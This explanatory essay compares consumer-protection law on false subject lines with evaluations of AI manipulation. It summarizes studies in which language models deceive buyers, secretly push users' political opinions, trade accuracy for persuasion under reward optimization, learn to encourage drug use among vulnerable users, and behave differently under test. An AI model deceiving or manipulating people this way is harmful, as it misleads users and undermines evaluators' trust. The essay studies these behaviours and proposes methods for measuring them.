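Many judges have paused their cases until the Ninth Circuit decides. Law360's *Home Depot, Keurig Spam Suits Paused For 9th Circ. Ruling* reports that one judge paused cases against Home Depot and Bed Bath & Beyond, and another sent cases against Macy's and Audible back to state court. A win for the retailers would probably move many lawsuits to state court rather than end them, because Washington's courts do not apply the federal rule on standing, and the state's highest court has held that receiving the email is the injury.

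### Could researchers use the ruling as a natural experiment?

The Old Navy decision sharply raised the cost of misleading subject lines in one state, on a known date that no researcher or retailer chose. This makes it much closer to a true natural experiment than an ordinary A/B test is. Researchers could use it to study how far companies' honesty depends on what deception costs them, though no published study seems to have done so.

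A researcher could estimate the effect of the April 2025 ruling by comparing emails to Washington residents with emails to people elsewhere, before and after the ruling, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose that 30% of "last day" subject lines were false in both places before the ruling, and that afterwards the share fell to 15% in Washington and 27% elsewhere. The three-point fall elsewhere presumably reflects trends that affected everybody, so the other 12 points of Washington's fall would be the estimated effect of the ruling.

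The main difficulty is that many retailers send the same email to the whole country. A cautious company might drop false deadlines everywhere, and the comparison would then miss much of the effect. Customers' lawyers have also brought similar cases in Maryland, Indiana and Florida, so companies had reason to change their emails there too. A researcher could instead compare retailers that have many customers in Washington with retailers that have few. This would also require an archive of emails from before the ruling, ideally one that recorded where each recipient lived.

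The 2026 amendment is less useful for this purpose. It lowered the damages and added the knowledge requirement at the same time, so a study could not easily separate their effects. The cost of sending a false subject line also did not drop on a single day, because the damages depended on when somebody sued. A company that sent one in April 2026 would owe $500 per email if somebody sued in May, but only $100 if they waited until July.

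### How does EU consumer law treat a false deadline?

The main EU rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has turned into national law. It covers every form of selling to consumers, so it applies to email subject lines. A message is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though each statement is true. In either case, the message must also be likely to make that consumer take a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have taken.

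This last condition serves the same purpose as materiality in US law, but courts interpret "decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), an Italian supermarket had advertised a cheap laptop that it did not have in stock. The EU's Court of Justice held that entering the shop counts as such a decision, as well as buying something. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive applies the same idea to clicking on a link or an ad. Opening an email is a similar step, so the boot shop could not easily defend "Re: your order" by pointing out that readers learned the truth before they paid.

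The directive bans some practices outright in an annex known as the blacklist, so authorities don't have to show any effect on customers. One is falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision. "Last day for 20% off" fits that description very closely. Because of the words "in order to", a shop might argue that it had no such purpose, but the general rule on false information would still apply.

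The blacklist also bans one kind of guilt trip, in which a seller tells a customer that the seller's job or livelihood will be in danger if the customer does not buy. The boot shop's "You never open our emails. Did we do something wrong?" is too mild to fall under this ban. It would also be hard to call aggressive under the general rules, which require harassment, coercion or undue influence.

Like US law, the directive allows ordinary exaggeration that sellers do not expect people to take literally, but it treats the seller's knowledge differently. Member states must let courts or authorities stop a misleading practice without proof that the seller was careless or meant to deceive, or that anybody lost money. The Court of Justice applied a similar principle in *CHS Tour Services* (2013). An Austrian travel agency had advertised that some hotels were available only through its ski holidays.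 The hotels had agreed to this by contract, but broke the agreement without telling the agency. The court held that an advertisement can be misleading even if the agency had met the professional standards expected of it.

EU law is stricter than Washington's amended law for the shop whose supplier lied about Italy, but the likely consequences are smaller because EU law does not give every recipient a fixed sum. Customers harmed by the practice can claim remedies, and national authorities can impose fines. For violations that several countries pursue together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries.

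Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, an authority can judge a highly personalized practice from the perspective of the single person who received it. If a company's software tailored a message to an anxious customer and the message deceived them, the company could not defend it by showing that most people would have seen through it.

### What do the EU's digital laws add?

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule covers more than false statements. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could pay for a blue tick, which users took as proof that X had verified the account.

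However, Article 25 will rarely affect marketing copy. It covers platforms that publish other people's content, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it does not apply to a shop that sells only its own boots. It also excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which include most attempts to sell something to a consumer.

The AI Act is the only one of these laws written specifically for manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

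1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, somebody takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The boot shop's language model might meet the first three conditions if its false deadline rushed customers into buying. It would almost certainly fail the fourth, since buying an unplanned pair of boots is not a significant harm. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends partly on how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the victims are. One example in the guidelines is a chatbot that imitates the voice of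 a friend or relative to commit fraud. Harm can also build up over time, so a system that repeatedly pushed people with gambling problems to bet could qualify even if each message had only a small effect.

The AI Act's preamble states that common and lawful advertising practices are not harmful manipulation in themselves, and the guidelines say companies may use AI to personalize ads. The guidelines are stricter about intent, and recognize that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because manipulation earns good feedback, without anybody planning it. Williams and colleagues observed something similar when they trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

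The harm threshold leaves a gap for AI that manipulates people in minor ways without misleading them. The Commission plans to address dark patterns and other online practices in a Digital Fairness Act. It held a public consultation in 2025, and its work programme scheduled a formal proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, so the Act could still change considerably before it becomes law.

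### What can Britain's regulator do?

Britain kept most of the EU's consumer rules after it left, then replaced its version of them in April 2025 with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The test is still whether a misleading message is likely to change the average consumer's decision, and false time limits are still listed as always unfair. As in the EU, companies generally need a person's consent to send marketing emails, with an exception for existing customers, whereas CAN-SPAM only requires companies to stop when asked.

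The larger change is in enforcement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's consumer regulator, used to need a court order to stop a company that refused to cooperate. It can now decide for itself that a company has broken the law and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The CMA's main cases about urgency claims began under the old system. It investigated Wowcher, which sells discount vouchers, over countdown timers and claims that products were running out. In 2024, Wowcher promised to change these practices. It also promised to return more than £4 million to customers over a membership they had joined through a pre-ticked box. The CMA also took the mattress company Emma Sleep to court over countdown timers and discount claims. In November 2025, it opened its first investigations under the new powers. One examined whether time-limited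 sales at the furniture retailer Wayfair ended when the company had said they would.

### How do the rules compare?

The table sets these rules beside CAN-SPAM. "Harm" means a loss or injury beyond receiving the message or taking a different decision.

| Rule | Must the message be false or misleading? | Must it matter to people's decisions? | Must the sender know? | Must it cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
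| CAN-SPAM (US) | Yes | Yes | Only when the government asks for money | No |
| Washington, lawsuits filed before 11 June 2026 | Yes | Not required by the text | No | No |
| Washington, lawsuits filed since then | Yes | Not required by the text | Yes, or the circumstances must imply it | No |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Yes, except for aggressive and certain other unfair practices | Yes, except for blacklisted practices | No | No |
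| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No, manipulation is enough | The design must deceive, manipulate or seriously impair free choice | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No, manipulation is enough | Yes | No intent to harm required | Yes, significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Yes, except for aggressive and certain other unfair practices | Yes, except for listed practices | Not for the CMA's fines | No |

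## What can evaluations of AI manipulation learn from marketing?

Evaluators of AI manipulation usually count suspect tactics in a model's answers or measure how much a conversation changes people's opinions. They rarely check whether a false claim in an answer affects a person's belief and then their choice, which is the test consumer law applies to advertisements. Evaluators could turn that test into a scoring procedure, and the marketing experiments show what else a reliable evaluation needs.

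### What do current evaluations measure?

The cheapest method is to give models a fixed set of prompts and count the bad answers. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour, including praising the developer's own products, posing as the user's friend, and changing the meaning of a text when asked only to summarize it. AI judges found such behaviour in 48% of the answers, with rates ranging from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for changed meanings.

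The 48% figure comes from provoking older models, so it isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users meet these behaviours. Kran and colleagues also conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but we can't tell from a model's answers what its developers intended.

A set of prompts also cannot show whether anyone changes their mind, so Google DeepMind runs tests with people. Since September 2025, its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Safety Framework, has included a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model would reach this threshold if someone could misuse the model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. Researchers cannot ethically cause such harm in an experiment, so they look for smaller effects.

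*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine of these studies, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some then read cards with arguments for one side, and the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In one version, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for example by giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign group that the researchers had invented.

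An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet on policy, the model changed no more minds when told to manipulate than when not, although it did better than the cards in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, perhaps because the model used them more on people who were already resisting. Counting tactics therefore does little to show whether they work.

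### Does more persuasion mean less accuracy?

The largest experiments on persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation. An AI fact-checker then rated 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

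One method they tested was best-of-N selection, which Nextdoor used for its subject lines. At each turn, the model drafted at least 12 replies, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. The table gives the effects, in percentage points, of four changes.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model (two Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
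| Training on successful conversations (the same models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a Llama model to make up information | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

The first and third rows show persuasion rising as accuracy falls. The last row suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people, since asking for more of them did not increase persuasion. Persuasion mostly rose with the number of checkable claims, whether or not they were true. The models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong.

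The percentages understate how much false information this can produce. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. A person talking to the most persuasive versions would receive roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 on average.

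### How persuasive is AI outside a survey?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with elite debaters and professional canvassers in a study of 18,978 text conversations. The models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters, four of whom were world champions, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In a separate test, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

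Speed accounted for much of the AI's advantage. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than coached debaters.

In both studies, participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone argued with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody) whenever the subject fitted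 the conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a simple question about supporting a monthly payment of $1,500, the campaign changed support by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21.

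A chatbot's influence depends on how often people see its argument, much as an email's sales depend on how often people open it. Four in ten people in the secret group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The secret instruction raised the share of people who saw the assistant's argument by 51 percentage points. If those people account for the whole effect, their opinions moved by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Rare exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between the secret and open conversations, and weak exposure explains a factor of about five. The assistant typically wrote 54 words on the subject in a secret conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

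The experiment tested a restrained instruction on one political issue, so it does not rule out stronger effects elsewhere. Shopping may offer many more chances to persuade. Someone who asks a chatbot for a book has already raised the subject a sponsor cares about, which may be why Salvi and colleagues found such large effects with sponsored books.

### What should an evaluation compare?

After evaluators test a model, a company may optimize its output by choosing the best of many drafts or by training the model on customers' reactions. Evaluators should therefore test the model before optimization and after optimization of several strengths. Meta's ad-writing model eventually produced worse ads while its predicted reward kept rising, and a single test could easily miss when that began.

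Suppose 2% of a model's drafts are misleading, and a reward model scores them one standard deviation higher on average than honest drafts. If the scores follow bell curves, the chance that the highest-scoring draft is misleading rises with the number of drafts.

| Drafts to choose from | Winners that are misleading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 64 | 13% |

If misleading drafts had no advantage, their share would stay at 2% however many drafts the company produced. A steady rise is therefore good evidence that the reward favours deception, and luck is a much less likely explanation for it than for one small increase.

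Evaluators also need to measure persuasion and accuracy on the same outputs. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* paired figures from two different training methods. The 2025 political experiments instead scored the same conversations for both persuasion and accuracy, so they could show that training on successful conversations made the Llama models more accurate without making them more persuasive.

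A human-written baseline shows whether AI is worse than what people would otherwise read or hear. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The human writers should have the same goal as the model, because Serra-Garcia's freelancers left out more details when she paid them for clicks. A comparison at equal length shows whether the AI argues better, and one in which each side writes as it normally would shows what people will face, so it helps to run both.

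The choice of baseline can change an evaluation's result. In Google DeepMind's health studies, the baseline cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they presented the arguments as reviews from other people. This may be one reason the model seemed weaker on health than on finance.

Results should include absolute rates, because readers need both the rate and the scale of use to judge the harm. The 14% rise in misleading pitches in *Moloch's Bargain* was only about three more per thousand, but on a platform that published ten million pitches, it would mean 32,000 more misleading ones.

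### Whom should evaluators follow, and for how long?

An average can hide severe effects on a few people. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot learned to encourage drug use only among the 2% of users who rewarded it. If 2% of the public were similarly vulnerable, Google DeepMind's 10,101 participants would include about 200 such people. Divided among three topics and three versions of the experiment, they would number about 22 per group, too few to reveal anything but a very large effect.

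Evaluators would need to recruit vulnerable people specifically, or have specialists judge what the model writes to such people. Using specialists is safer when the conversation is about something like gambling or suicide.

Some effects of persuasion fade, and others appear only later. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) followed up with 2,782 participants after five to ten months. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be due to chance. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. But people had already given money the first time, so even a short-lived belief can cost them money.

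Distrust may take longer to show up in behaviour. After eight weeks, people in Velez and colleagues' secret group were somewhat more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it, but they had sent about as many messages as everyone else. The researchers were paying participants for at least ten conversations a week, which probably kept some dissatisfied users from leaving. An evaluation that relied on usage would have missed their dissatisfaction. Following them after the payments stopped could have shown whether they left.

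### How would the legal test work as a score?

An evaluator can turn the FTC's test of deception into three measurements:

1. What do people believe after reading the message?
2. Is that belief true?
3. Does correcting it change what they choose?

The trained model in *Moloch's Bargain* advertised a watch case as silicone without any evidence. Suppose evaluators learn from the manufacturer that the case is rigid plastic. They randomly assign watch owners to three groups of 500, show each group a different pitch, and ask everyone to choose between this case and a rival. Then they ask the owners what the case is made of. The results below are invented.

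| Pitch | Believe it is silicone | Choose this case |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's pitch, no material mentioned | 15% | 40% |
| Trained model's pitch | 70% | 52% |
| The same pitch, corrected to "rigid plastic" | 5% | 43% |

The first group shows how many people would guess silicone anyway. The trained model's pitch raises that share by 55 percentage points, so it clearly conveys this false claim. Correcting the claim reduces the share who choose the case by nine points, so the claim also affects people's decisions. The trained pitch beat the untrained one by 12 points, but it would have won by only three if it had named the correct material. A click test would have recorded all 12 points as an improvement in the writing.

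People are bad at noticing when someone has misled them, so the first question is about what they believe. In the 2026 persuasion study, whether listeners thought the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of ads inside chatbot answers, raters choose which of two ads they would be more likely to click and, separately, which feels more trustworthy and less manipulative. Their answers can identify a pushy ad that wins clicks, but not a false claim that the raters believe.

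Answering the second question requires a record of the facts. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses one in a simulated used-car sale. A scripted buyer asks five factual questions, and a fixed rule compares each answer with the car's record and labels it accurate, misleading or false. In one example, the car had done 150,000 km, but its listing said 90,000 km. Gemini 3.1 Pro told the buyer 90,000 and praised the "fantastic mileage", which the rule labeled false. It then described two collisions as minor "cosmetic bumps", which the rule labeled misleading.

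If nobody can establish the facts, the claim belongs in a separate category for unsupported claims. The real pitch about silicone would go there, since El and Zou did not establish what the case was made of.

An easier way to answer the third question is to correct people afterwards and ask them again. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) measured belief before a conversation, after it, and again after the researchers had explained the deception. Salvi and colleagues checked whether people kept their chosen book after learning which books were sponsored. But the share who kept their book fell by 3.2 percentage points even when the chatbot had described every book neutrally, compared with about five after active persuasion. Some people may have been reacting to the hidden sponsorship itself, or to their part in a deceptive experiment. Showing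 the corrected pitch to a separate group, as in the example, avoids this problem.

Evaluators can answer all three questions without knowing what the model intended. The used-car answer is false whether the model set out to deceive the buyer or just repeated the listing, and the buyer loses the same amount either way. Intent may matter when developers choose a remedy, since better data would fix an innocent mistake but not a deliberate strategy. Evaluators can investigate intent after they have found the false claim.

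Testing every output on 1,500 people would be far too expensive. An AI judge could first compare all the outputs with the product facts, and people could then read random samples of the flagged and unflagged outputs, including the unflagged ones to find what the judge missed.

### How many outputs does a test need?

Misleading claims are rare in most ordinary copy, so evaluators need many outputs to tell whether they have become more common. If the misleading share rises from p₁ to p₂, the number needed from each version of the model is approximately

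n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. By this formula, detecting the rise from 2.28% to 2.60% in *Moloch's Bargain* would take about 36,500 outputs per version, but the experiment had 1,024.

| Misleading before | Misleading after | Outputs needed per version |
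|---|---|---|
| 2.28% | 2.60% | 36,500 |
| 2.28% | 3.42% | 3,300 |
| 2.28% | 4.56% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 22.8% | 3,400 |

El and Zou's sample was therefore large enough to detect a doubling of the share of misleading pitches, but not the increase they reported. Writing 36 pitches for each of their 1,024 products would bring the number of pitches close to 36,500. However, a model may repeat its mistakes about a product, so those pitches would probably provide less information than pitches for 36,500 different products.

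Stronger optimization makes the effect easier to find. In the example with 16 drafts, the share of misleading outputs rose from 2% to 8%, and about 200 outputs per version would be enough to detect that increase. An evaluator who can check only a few hundred outputs should therefore compare the untouched model with a heavily optimized one first, and test the settings in between if a difference appears.

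Evaluators can also save effort by choosing products whose descriptions leave out something customers want to know, such as the material, so that a model has more opportunity to invent it. If 20% of pitches then contain a false claim, detecting a 14% relative increase takes about 3,400 outputs (last row of the table) instead of 36,500. The test shows whether training makes the model worse, but it has the same disadvantage as *DarkBench*, because its rates no longer describe ordinary products.

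### Does a deception score miss other manipulation?

Consumer law mostly doesn't restrict messages that pressure people without misleading them, so a score based on that law would leave most such messages out. Only a few of the eight tactics in Google DeepMind's studies, such as false promises and false urgency, necessarily involve a false claim.

The sponsored books show how large this gap could be. The chatbot fabricated information only three percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing other books. But it was much more likely to add warnings to the books without a sponsor, or to describe them flatly. These two habits were also the strongest predictors of whether a participant chose a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary them at random.

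Asking people what they believe about the alternatives would catch some of this. If participants wrongly concluded that the other books did not suit them, the chatbot misled them by omission. But if they knew the other books were just as suitable and felt more excited about the sponsored one, the deception score would not reflect the chatbot's influence. It is best to treat that score as a minimum estimate of manipulation and report tactics such as guilt and fear separately. A bad deception score is a problem even if the model's other results are good.

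### Can a test of short copy apply to long conversations?

A subject line makes one claim, while a persuasive AI may make dozens. The AI can also hold a conversation, and in the 2025 political experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. Rates of persuasion from marketing copy therefore probably understate how persuasive a chatbot can be once somebody engages with it.

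The scoring procedure can still work for a conversation if evaluators focus on the few facts that matter most to the decision. After a chat about investment funds, evaluators could ask people about the fees and the risk of loss, compare the answers with the truth, and check whether correct information would change how much people invest. The sample-size formula also applies, but it has to count conversations rather than individual claims, because claims in the same conversation are not independent.

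Marketing tests are much less useful for understanding trust that builds over months. Velez and colleagues' participants trusted the assistant only slightly more after the first four weeks, and the effect of its arguments did not clearly grow with repeated exposure. Someone who has confided in a companion app for a year may respond very differently, and only studies of such people can show whether they do.

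### What if the judge is wrong, or the model recognizes the test?

An AI judge's error rate can be larger than the effect an evaluator is looking for. Suppose a judge catches 80% of misleading pitches and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Detecting the rise from 2.28% to 2.60% would then take about 70,000 outputs instead of 36,500.

A bigger danger is that optimization changes how often the judge errs. If a livelier style made the judge flag 1.3% of honest pitches instead of 1%, the recorded rate would rise by 0.29 percentage points even though the pitches were no less honest. That is nearly the whole increase reported in *Moloch's Bargain*. Evaluators should have people check samples from the original and optimized models, and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each.

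Using more than one judge also helps. In *DarkBench*, a Gemini judge rated its own model family as less biased towards Google's products than the other two judges did. Tang and colleagues checked sellers' claims with two judges, and both found a large gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the other four seller models. Their main judge ignored vague promises such as "complete product data", so they counted those separately and found that the four more careful sellers made fewer of them than the original descriptions had. Judges can still make errors despite these checks, but such errors are very unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the other sellers.

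A model may also behave better in a test than with customers, though in some tests it behaves worse. In Google DeepMind's studies, Gemini used more manipulative tactics with simulated users than with real people. Evaluators can reduce this difference by replaying real conversations, with users' permission. Velez and colleagues did this before their secret campaign began, to predict how often the assistant would have a chance to argue its case with each person. The third of users with the most predicted chances later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest.

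Consumer regulators avoid most of this problem by examining messages that companies have already sent. Evaluators could do the same with a random sample of a deployed model's conversations, as long as they protect users' privacy. The company's A/B tests would also be useful, since the records in the Credit Karma case showed which claim won and why Credit Karma thought it worked. A high rate of false claims before release is good evidence of a problem, but evaluators would still need to check a low rate against what the model tells real customers.
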